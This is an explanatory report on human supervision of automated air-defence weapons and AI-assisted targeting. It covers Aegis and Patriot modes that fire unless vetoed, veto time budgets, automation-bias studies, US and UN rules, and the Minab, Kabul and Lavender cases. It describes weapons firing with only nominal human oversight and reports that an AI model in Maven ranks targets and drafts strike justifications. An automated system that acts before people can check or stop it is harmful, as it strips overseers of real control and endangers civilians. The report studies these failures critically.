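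Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, recalled the shootdown on 6 December but gave no findings. The cause of the Kuwait shootdown is not public, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the fault lay in the identification, the order or a failure to stop the order.

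## Supervising weapons that fire unless a person stops them

Officers on USS Gettysburg decided to fire both missiles, but the ship's Aegis combat system can also fire without anyone deciding. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis setting called Auto-Special, in which the system attacks any threat that meets preset criteria unless someone halts it. Patriot's automatic mode works the same way. In both modes, the human on the loop can prevent a mistake only if there is enough time to notice it.

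### Consent and exception

Engineers call it management by consent when the machine proposes a shot and waits for approval, and management by exception when it fires unless someone vetoes the shot. A supervisor with unlimited time would get the same results either way, by allowing the shots that seemed right and stopping the others. But if the supervisor does not answer in time, a weapon managed by consent holds its fire and one managed by exception shoots, whether the object is an airliner or a missile.

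A supervisor may fail to answer because they are distracted by another track, their headset is broken or a window is badly placed on the screen. A weapon that fires unless stopped will fire in all of these cases, just as if the supervisor had agreed. It will also fire if the supervisor has doubts but doesn't veto the shot. A supervisor who thinks "that looks slow for a missile" and wants another ten seconds must either veto a shot that may be needed or let it go ahead.

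The firing threshold worked out earlier can help a commander choose between the two. If the tracks that go unanswered are more likely to be hostile than the threshold requires, the weapon should fire at them. Otherwise it should wait. The right choice can therefore change within a day, as enemy missiles and friendly aircraft come and go.

### A time budget for one veto

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT class, gives rough times for a Patriot engagement in which the crew approves the shot. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. The crew then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and most of the variation comes from the time the crew takes to check the target.

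For a weapon that fires by itself, the time budget has to end with a chance for a person to veto the launch. The times below are invented but reasonable for a supervisor who is awake, trained and watching the right screen. Suppose the computer must launch within 60 seconds of first detecting the object, or the interceptor will arrive too late.

| Step | Time taken | Time since first detection |
|---|---|---|
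| The computer builds a track and labels it a missile | 12 s | 12 s |
| The display shows an alert | 2 s | 14 s |
| The supervisor notices it | 8 s | 22 s |
| The supervisor checks speed, height, IFF and the last radar return | 25 s | 47 s |
| The supervisor vetoes the shot and the computer cancels it | 5 s | 52 s |

The supervisor has eight seconds to spare on average, but the time they need varies. If their total time is normally distributed with a mean of 52 seconds and a standard deviation of ten seconds, they finish within 60 seconds only 79% of the time.

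Finishing in time is also not enough. The supervisor has to notice the alert at all, recognise that the label is wrong, and send a stop command that works:

chance of stopping a wrong shot = noticing × finishing in time × recognising the error × a working stop command

If the other three chances are 95%, 80% and 98%, the result is:

0.95 × 0.79 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.59

A fairly good supervisor with a fairly good display would therefore miss about four wrong shots in ten.

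This assumes that the computer waits until the last useful moment. Designers have a good reason to make it fire earlier, because that leaves time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. Suppose it fires 35 seconds after detection. The supervisor notices the alert at 22 seconds and needs five seconds for the veto, which leaves eight seconds for a check that takes 25. The chance of finishing the check in time falls to about 4%, and the chance of stopping a wrong shot to about 3%. Because the veto button still works, an official could truthfully describe the weapon as supervised, even though the supervision is nominal.

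The time a supervisor has to intervene depends on when the weapon will fire, which may be well before the enemy missile would arrive. A display could count down to the interceptor's launch and let the supervisor pause it briefly as well as veto it. A supervisor in doubt could then get ten more seconds without giving up the shot. If the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight or make it miss, they can also use its flight time to decide.

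### Several tracks at once

In the example with a launch at 60 seconds, the supervisor has 33 seconds to check a single track, after allowing eight seconds to notice the alert and five to veto. If several tracks appear together, the supervisor has about 16 seconds each for two tracks, eight seconds each for four tracks, and four seconds each for eight tracks. A supervisor may do better to check one suspicious track properly and leave the others unchecked, but only if the display shows which track is suspicious.

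Tracks that arrive one after another cause a different problem, because a queue builds up before the supervisor is fully occupied. If tracks arrive at random, each takes s seconds to deal with, and the supervisor is busy for a fraction b of the time, the average wait before anyone looks at a new track is:

wait = s × b / (2 × (1 − b))

Suppose each track takes the supervisor 30 seconds. If one arrives every 80 seconds on average, the supervisor is busy 37.5% of the time and a new track waits nine seconds. If traffic doubles to one every 40 seconds, the supervisor is busy 75% of the time and the wait is five times as long, at 45 seconds. Added to the 14 seconds before the alert appears, that wait uses up almost the whole minute.

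*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a similar limit. In the study, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, they did markedly worse on three performance measures and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once people are busy about 70% of the time. That figure is only a guide here, because redirecting one's own missile is a different task from vetoing a shot, but a supervisor who looks comfortably occupied may already be close to the limit.

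A second supervisor helps if the two divide the tracks clearly. If both watch every track, each may assume the other is checking an unusual one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Research on automation bias suggests that the supervisor may recognise a wrong label less often than the 80% of the time assumed so far. Kahn and colleagues divide the errors from this bias into omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and commission, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) argued that people tend to stop looking for evidence against a computer's answer once it is offered, and that time pressure makes this worse.

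Dzindolet and colleagues tested the tendency in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001). They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At all three levels, even 60%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss, the students were more likely to follow the aid's mistakes than to ignore its correct advice.

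People can also trust a machine too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues reported three further studies with similar slides. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it. This is a problem for trainers, because explaining how a system fails can make operators more comfortable with it without making them better at catching its failures.

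Telling people how often the aid is right seems to work better. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) reports an experiment in which 24 participants decided whether to shoot in a simulation. Their aid, like IFF, could identify a friend with a working transponder but called everything else "unknown". The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately. The new shift on Gettysburg was like the uninformed half, since nobody had told them that IFF was failing.

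The largest of these experiments is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Kahn is also the lead author of the study of Aegis and Patriot.) Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect of knowledge levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more prone to automation bias, but this is an inference from differences between people. The researchers did not train anyone and measure the change.

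*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared three ways of controlling one, two or four simulated drones: manually, by consent (the machine acts only if the operator approves) and by exception (the machine acts unless the operator stops it). The 12 participants had an aid that was right either always or 95% of the time. Control by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This is the most direct evidence here for requiring approval before the machine acts, but a study of 12 people operating at most four simulated drones cannot settle the matter for a battery facing a missile attack.

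In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared aids that organised information with aids that recommended a decision. Their 18 participants had to match targets with units that could attack them. Reliable aids of either kind made people faster. When a generally reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more if the aid recommended decisions than if it only organised information. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee correct recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. A weapon that fires unless a person stops it goes further than recommending, because the computer has already made the decision and the person has to override it.

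### Showing uncertainty on the display

A symbol that looks equally solid whether the computer is 55% or 99% sure gives the supervisor no reason to check one track rather than another. In *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) asked participants to identify radar contacts as friendly or hostile. One group saw icons that became less distinct as the identity became less certain, another saw sharp icons with a numerical probability, and a third saw the less distinct icons with the number as well. The group that saw the less distinct icons without numbers did better than the others on some measures and as well on the rest.

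That result matters for a supervisor with eight seconds per track, because people can see that an icon is blurred without reading anything. But blurring must represent only one kind of uncertainty. Iran Air 655 had a known position but an uncertain identity. Other tracks may have the reverse, and an icon that blurred in both cases would not show which was uncertain.

Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, used a simulated submarine task in which the target's location was uncertain. Participants made better judgements with an ellipse showing where the target might be than with a verbal description of the same uncertainty. This favours displaying the error region that a tracking filter already calculates, although an ellipse would not have shown that United 93 had already crashed.

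Neither experiment tested a display of how long ago a sensor last detected the object. A cautious designer would test it with real crews before adding it to a crowded screen, because a number that changes every second could distract a supervisor from the track that needs attention.

### What volunteers can show about crews

Investigators of shootdowns study cases in which a crew accepted a wrong label, but seldom those in which a crew rejected one. In a laboratory, researchers can count both and can change one feature at a time, such as whether people know how reliable the aid is. Experiments are therefore good evidence of whether a feature makes people more or less likely to accept a label.

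Experiments like the one at Fort Sill are poor evidence of how often crews will make a mistake. Even the best aid in that experiment was wrong on about 23 of 226 slides, so students had plenty of chances to learn that it made mistakes. A crew member may never see a serious mislabelling before the one that matters. A volunteer would have to judge about 10,000 tracks to see ten errors from a system that is wrong once in 1,000. Volunteers also know that nobody will die, and they work without a captain watching or a missile approaching.

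Professional crews have advantages over volunteers because they know their equipment and have colleagues who can object, but they also encounter fewer errors, have more tasks and face more pressure to act. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. A crew with time and a useful screen can still overcome the bias, as a Patriot crew did in 2003 when it held its fire on a jet that appeared as a missile.

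### How the Army and the Navy set the default

Kahn and colleagues show that US Army and Navy crews use similar weapon systems differently. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can each label tracks, recommend targets and fire. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. The Navy preferred people to decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

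Aegis also lets a crew automate parts of the job separately. One set of rules sends IFF queries, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. A crew can therefore get help with a busy screen without letting the computer choose targets. Removing tracks is risky, though, because a supervisor can't check a track that is no longer displayed.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build automation bias into their procedures, and the Patriot record supports this conclusion. They write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Bertuccelli wrote a year after the war that the shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. Both accounts may be partly right, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, while the missiles that killed the F/A-18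 pilot seem to have launched without such a decision. If so, requiring a person's consent would not have saved the Tornado.

The Navy's preference for human decisions also did not save Iran Air 655. Kahn and colleagues overstate the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The computers recorded a civilian code and a climb, but an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty, but told crews short of time to assume that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy. A crew could doubt its equipment, follow this advice, and still shoot down a friendly aircraft because IFF equipment had failed.

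The comparison cannot show which service has the safer approach, because there have been only a few accidents and a cruiser travelling with an aircraft carrier does a different job from a battery guarding an air base. Gettysburg's crew fired at two of their own carrier's jets in December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study describing the Navy as biased towards the human.

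### When asking for consent costs lives

The case for automatic fire is strongest when many missiles arrive together. Suppose 20 missiles come in over two minutes and one officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve 12, and the other eight get through. If each kills five people, waiting for consent has cost 40 lives. Automatic fire would have engaged all 20. Even if it also carried a one in ten chance of shooting down a friendly jet with two people aboard, that adds only 0.2 expected deaths. (The comparison assumes that every interceptor hits.)

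The result reverses in a quiet week with no missiles and ten friendly aircraft that the computer mislabels. Using the probabilities from the time budget, a weapon that fires unless a supervisor stops it would attack about four of them. A weapon that needs a supervisor's consent would attack one or two, because it would fire only when the supervisor finished the check and still got it wrong. Requiring consent has no disadvantage in such a week because there are no missiles to intercept.

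Between these cases, the answer depends on what a missile would do if it got through. Bertuccelli put the deaths from failing to launch at possibly thousands and the deaths from hitting a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, the threshold for firing is a probability of about 1% that the missile is real. A crew that accepted those figures would be right to fire at a symbol that was false 49 times out of 50. Bertuccelli was puzzled that crews kept using the automatic mode although they knew that the radar produced false targets, and this low threshold helps to explain why they did.

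But few missiles kill thousands. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran killed 28 people, and many missiles with ordinary explosives land where they kill nobody. If the average is one death per missile and a friendly jet carries two people, the threshold rises to 67%, and it is higher if airliners are flying nearby. Intelligence about enemy warheads and the presence of airliners can therefore affect the choice of mode more than anything on the radar screen.

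Instead of approving every shot or none, a commander could give consent once for a whole attack. For example, the commander could allow automatic fire for ten minutes at ballistic missiles coming from one direction, while aircraft approaching from elsewhere would still need individual approval. This saves time on the tracks that are easiest to classify, and the permission expires even if the commander forgets to cancel it. It would not help against a false track that was shaped like a ballistic missile's and came from the permitted direction, as Patriot crews seem to have encountered in 2003.

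### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, a missile defence system the United States is planning, would leave much less time for each decision. It is meant to combine ground and space sensors with interceptors, some of them in orbit. According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, the Space Force plans to demonstrate orbiting interceptors as part of the system in 2028. They are meant to attack missiles in several phases of flight, including while the engines are burning.

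A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If satellites took 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor needed 110 seconds to reach it, 25 seconds would be left for everything else. One person could perhaps approve one shot in that time. La Nación reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants to replace separate systems that depend on decisions made at human speed with an automated network that responds in milliseconds.

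General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme and argue that in a large attack nobody will have time to decide on each shot, because interceptors would have to be assigned to missiles, and decoys separated from warheads, within seconds.

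Guetlein's scale keeps a human check in peacetime, when it is most useful because almost every alarm is false. The scale is weakest at the switch from one mode to the other. During NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, a rule that reduced human control as the number of missiles rose would have reduced it just as officers were discovering that there was no attack. The decision to switch modes should therefore require evidence from independent sensors, and preferably be made by someone who is not also handling individual tracks.

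A mistaken interceptor launch would be much less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, which is a fair argument for accepting more automation in missile defence than in a retaliatory force. An interceptor launched by mistake could still destroy a rocket carrying astronauts or a satellite, and another nuclear power might not understand what it was seeing.

### American rules in late 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers supervised weapons as well as fully autonomous ones. The January 2023 version requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement before a supervised weapon does unacceptable damage. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, a description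 that closely fits Patriot and Aegis, do not need the special senior review that the directive requires for other autonomous weapons.

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the policy within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it also requires a yearly review so that the policy keeps pace with AI. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

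Other official statements differ on the role people will keep. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the document's description of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is control by exception. The document also says that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

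The department went further in a statement reported by NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. This is wrong by the usual definition, because a Patriot in automatic mode does not wait for approval. The department may be using "in the loop" to mean any human involvement. If so, its assurance covers both a crew that approves each shot and one that has 13 seconds to stop it. The Pentagon discloses little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't easily find out which kind of control a weapon has.

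### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That wording seems to include weapons that fire unless a person stops them, although the draft would allow some types to be excluded.

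The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to reduce automation bias as far as possible. They were also to make sure that people could deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", which the draft did not define. In the example above, a stop command that arrives 52 seconds after detection would be in time if the weapon fires at 60 seconds, but too late if it fires at 35.

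A later draft, from July 2026, was more detailed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the draft's requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), praised a provision that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission. Both organisations wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

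The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, because these are less likely to turn out to be civilian. Air defence against missiles would satisfy that rule, and the ICRC is right that the rule would remove many of the hardest cases. But the restriction depends on how the weapon itself classifies targets. Patriot was supposed to be attacking missiles in 2003, and a rule limiting it to missiles would not have prevented it from firing at targets that its computer misclassified as missiles.

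The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

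The conference that received the report ended in Geneva on 21 November. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on such rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any country could block them. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

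### The missing requirement

Neither the 2023 directive nor the December 2025 UN draft requires a supervisor to know which sensor last detected the target or when. The closest provision in the American directive covers feedback about the system's status. A crew could see that every launcher is ready and the radar is working, yet still be looking at a track that has received no return for a minute.

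Traceability, which the July draft included, could help if it covered the data behind each track, but engineers might instead satisfy it with a log that investigators read after an attack. The December draft called for an understandable interface, which could still use clear symbols that don't show how old their data is.

A requirement to show the age and source of track data would add little work where the information already exists, as it does in the European air traffic format. The supervisor should see this information early enough to use it before the weapon fires. Rules of engagement and operating procedures, many of them classified, may already require this for particular weapons.

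## Approving targets proposed by AI systems

Requiring a person to approve every attack would not have prevented the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. People reviewed the site at several stages before 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. They had days to decide on a fixed target, but they believed it was a naval facility. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, most of them children.

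Software had helped put the site on the first day's target list. Such software can propose targets far faster than people can investigate them, so those who approve a strike may know little beyond what it shows them.

### From data to a proposed target

The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on what Maven does. He says it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and suggests a direction of attack and a munition.

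A target can reach Maven either through computer vision, which might detect a missile launcher on a road in recent imagery, or from a list of fixed sites that analysts have kept for decades. Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the naval complex at Minab was probably on such a list.

Reports differ on what Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, does inside Maven. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. According to Military Times, it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. An approver needs to know which of these is true, because a summary can leave out an analyst's doubts and a ranking can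 move a poorly supported target up the list.

After the software proposes a target, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and "targeteers" (who match targets with weapons) traditionally review it before a commander decides. They review pre-planned targets again in the last day or two before a strike. American doctrine also offers an optional check, called target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate.

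### What it is, who it is and where they will be

A proposed target may depend on up to three separate inferences, each with its own evidence.

| Question | Usual evidence | Example of an error | How long an answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this object? | Images, database records | A school labelled as a naval site | Often years for a building |
| Who is this person? | Behaviour, contacts, phone use | An aid worker taken for a bomber | Months, if it was right to begin with |
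| Where will they be when the weapon arrives? | Last sighting or phone signal | A strike on a home the target has left | Minutes or hours |

Software can detect a vehicle correctly, and the people approving an attack can still be wrong about who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American special forces raid in October 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near Barisha in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and later said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

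If Barakat's account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone was wrong about the people in it. A better object detector would not have helped those people, and might have made the attack more likely, since nobody had noticed the vehicle without the software.

### Minab: a record nobody corrected

The Pentagon has apparently still not published its investigation of the Minab strike. In October 2026, officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed officials who took part and spoke to Bloomberg. Their account, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is detailed, but nobody can yet check it against the report.

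The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. According to Military Times, Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall appeared between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. Builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

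At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the main database from which the military develops targets, so the label there stayed the same. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

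NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because seven years before the strike was early 2019. The targeting image may have been slightly older or less sharp than reported, or people may have looked at a playground without recognising it, in which case the image's age was only part of the problem.

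In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to compile and assess a list of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

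Reviewers remained highly confident in the target's military label throughout the process, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Approvals based on the same database entry are not independent, just as reports copied from one radar are not. Five reviewers who each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a wrong label would together miss only 3% of wrong labels, but five who relied on the same entry would miss them all.

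The Pentagon had teams that mapped where civilians lived and worked near targets, and they might have assessed the site differently, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90%. At US Central Command, which ran the attack, the team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether it would have led to a warning. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for target vetting, though a former senior intelligence official told reporters that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

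### Whether AI was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, because people had gathered the intelligence, read the satellite photographs and kept the target list. Lawfare also blamed the Pentagon, not AI. In September, the officials from the investigation agreed that the record was out of date, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Those staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why.

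Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. On the published evidence, the company is right that Maven did not create the wrong label. But software can contribute to an error without malfunctioning. If staff thought Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves, and apparently neither Maven nor the staff checked it for the Minab site. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain", which is a stronger claim than the officials made.

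Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave Military Times a different explanation. He thought the main problem was how close the school stood to a military site, though he had no inside knowledge. The findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission, published in September, count against this. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The United States rejected the findings. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

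Minab therefore differs from United 93, where no sensor could observe an aircraft that had already crashed. Satellites photographed the school for years, and an analyst noticed the change. Association failed because nobody attached the new observation to the relevant record. The person approving the strike was in much the same position as if nobody had looked at the site since the naval unit was there.

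### How a building's label ages, and how software could help

A building's position doesn't drift as an aircraft's does, but its label becomes less reliable every year. Suppose one military site in 200 turns to civilian use each year. The chance that a label is still right after n years without a check is:

0.995^n

If one site in 200 changed use each year, about 34 sites on a list of 1,000 would have become something else after seven years. That rate is invented, and the real one is probably higher where cities are growing. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

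AI could do the most good in checking targets. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and that software can examine far more of both than people can. Reuters reported that the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can also compare two satellite images pixel by pixel. But people commonly sent an image for that comparison only after noticing something odd, and someone with only an old image would not have seen the change.

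Suppose instead that software compared all 1,000 sites with recent images and public maps. If it flagged 90% of the sites that had changed and, by mistake, 5% of the others, it would flag 31 changed sites and 48 unchanged ones. Staff could spend an hour on each of those 79, which is about two weeks' work for one person or a day's work for ten. Three changed sites would remain on the list, instead of 34.

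After the strike, Palantir built something like this into Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions recheck intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and that they have already caught some anomalies. The number they miss is not public. Approvers may also start to treat unflagged sites as verified, which is a form of automation bias. Some Central Command staff apparently did something similar before the functions existed.

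When software flags a proposed target as a possible civilian site, the flag should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target, because an enemy could list a barracks as a school on a public map. The software also needs a recent image for its comparison. If it uses the same old photograph as everyone else, it will miss the same changes to the site.

### Kabul: eight hours of live video

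Recent observation of a target is not enough when the person's identity is uncertain. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

American forces had watched the car for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and some 170 Afghans at the airport three days earlier, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Corolla. Analysts saw Ahmadi stop at a building they linked to Islamic State, pick up passengers and load containers. They thought the containers held explosives, but it was most likely water.

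No public account suggests that AI identified the car. The case is still relevant because old data, the usual excuse, cannot explain the mistake. The position was accurate to within metres, the video was live, and the observers had most of a day to watch the car.

The hours of video added little evidence, by the odds calculation used earlier. An aid worker also collects colleagues, stops at offices and carries heavy containers. If each of these acts is as likely from an aid worker as from a bomber, the odds after eight hours are the same as at the start. The watchers seem to have counted each act as further confirmation that they were following a bomber.

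Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He found that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the team's conclusions. That person could have asked whether an innocent driver might have acted the same way that day.

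### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Israel's military has reportedly used software to infer who people are and where to find them. The main account appeared in April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and Local Call, a Hebrew news site. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

According to these officers, a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar features. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit gives examples, such as being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

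The army approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The officers said errors could occur when people's communications resembled those of militants. These people included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and anyone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The number of people marked also depended on the threshold score commanders set, which one officer said kept changing.

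One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in such roles. This check would reveal a mistake if a militant's wife were now using his phone, but not if his brother were.

"Where's Daddy?" was a separate tool that alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. The army often bombed him there, the officers said, because a home was easier to find than a man on the move. Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb, and families died in strikes on men who had already left. One officer recalled attacking houses many times when the target was not in. Officers sometimes checked again before a strike, but sometimes they relied on the target having been home in the last few hours.

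Each uncertain step lowers the chance of hitting the intended person. Take the 90% for Lavender's label and suppose, for illustration, that the phone belongs to the marked man 95% of the time. Suppose also that he has a 10% chance of leaving home in each hour after the alert. Five hours later, the chance that the strike hits a militant at home is:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90^5 = 0.50

An officer who remembers only that the system is "90% accurate" would therefore be badly wrong about half of such strikes. Checking the target's location again just before release would raise the share of correct strikes to about 86%. The check would not protect people the software had mislabelled, or the families of those it had labelled correctly.

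The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

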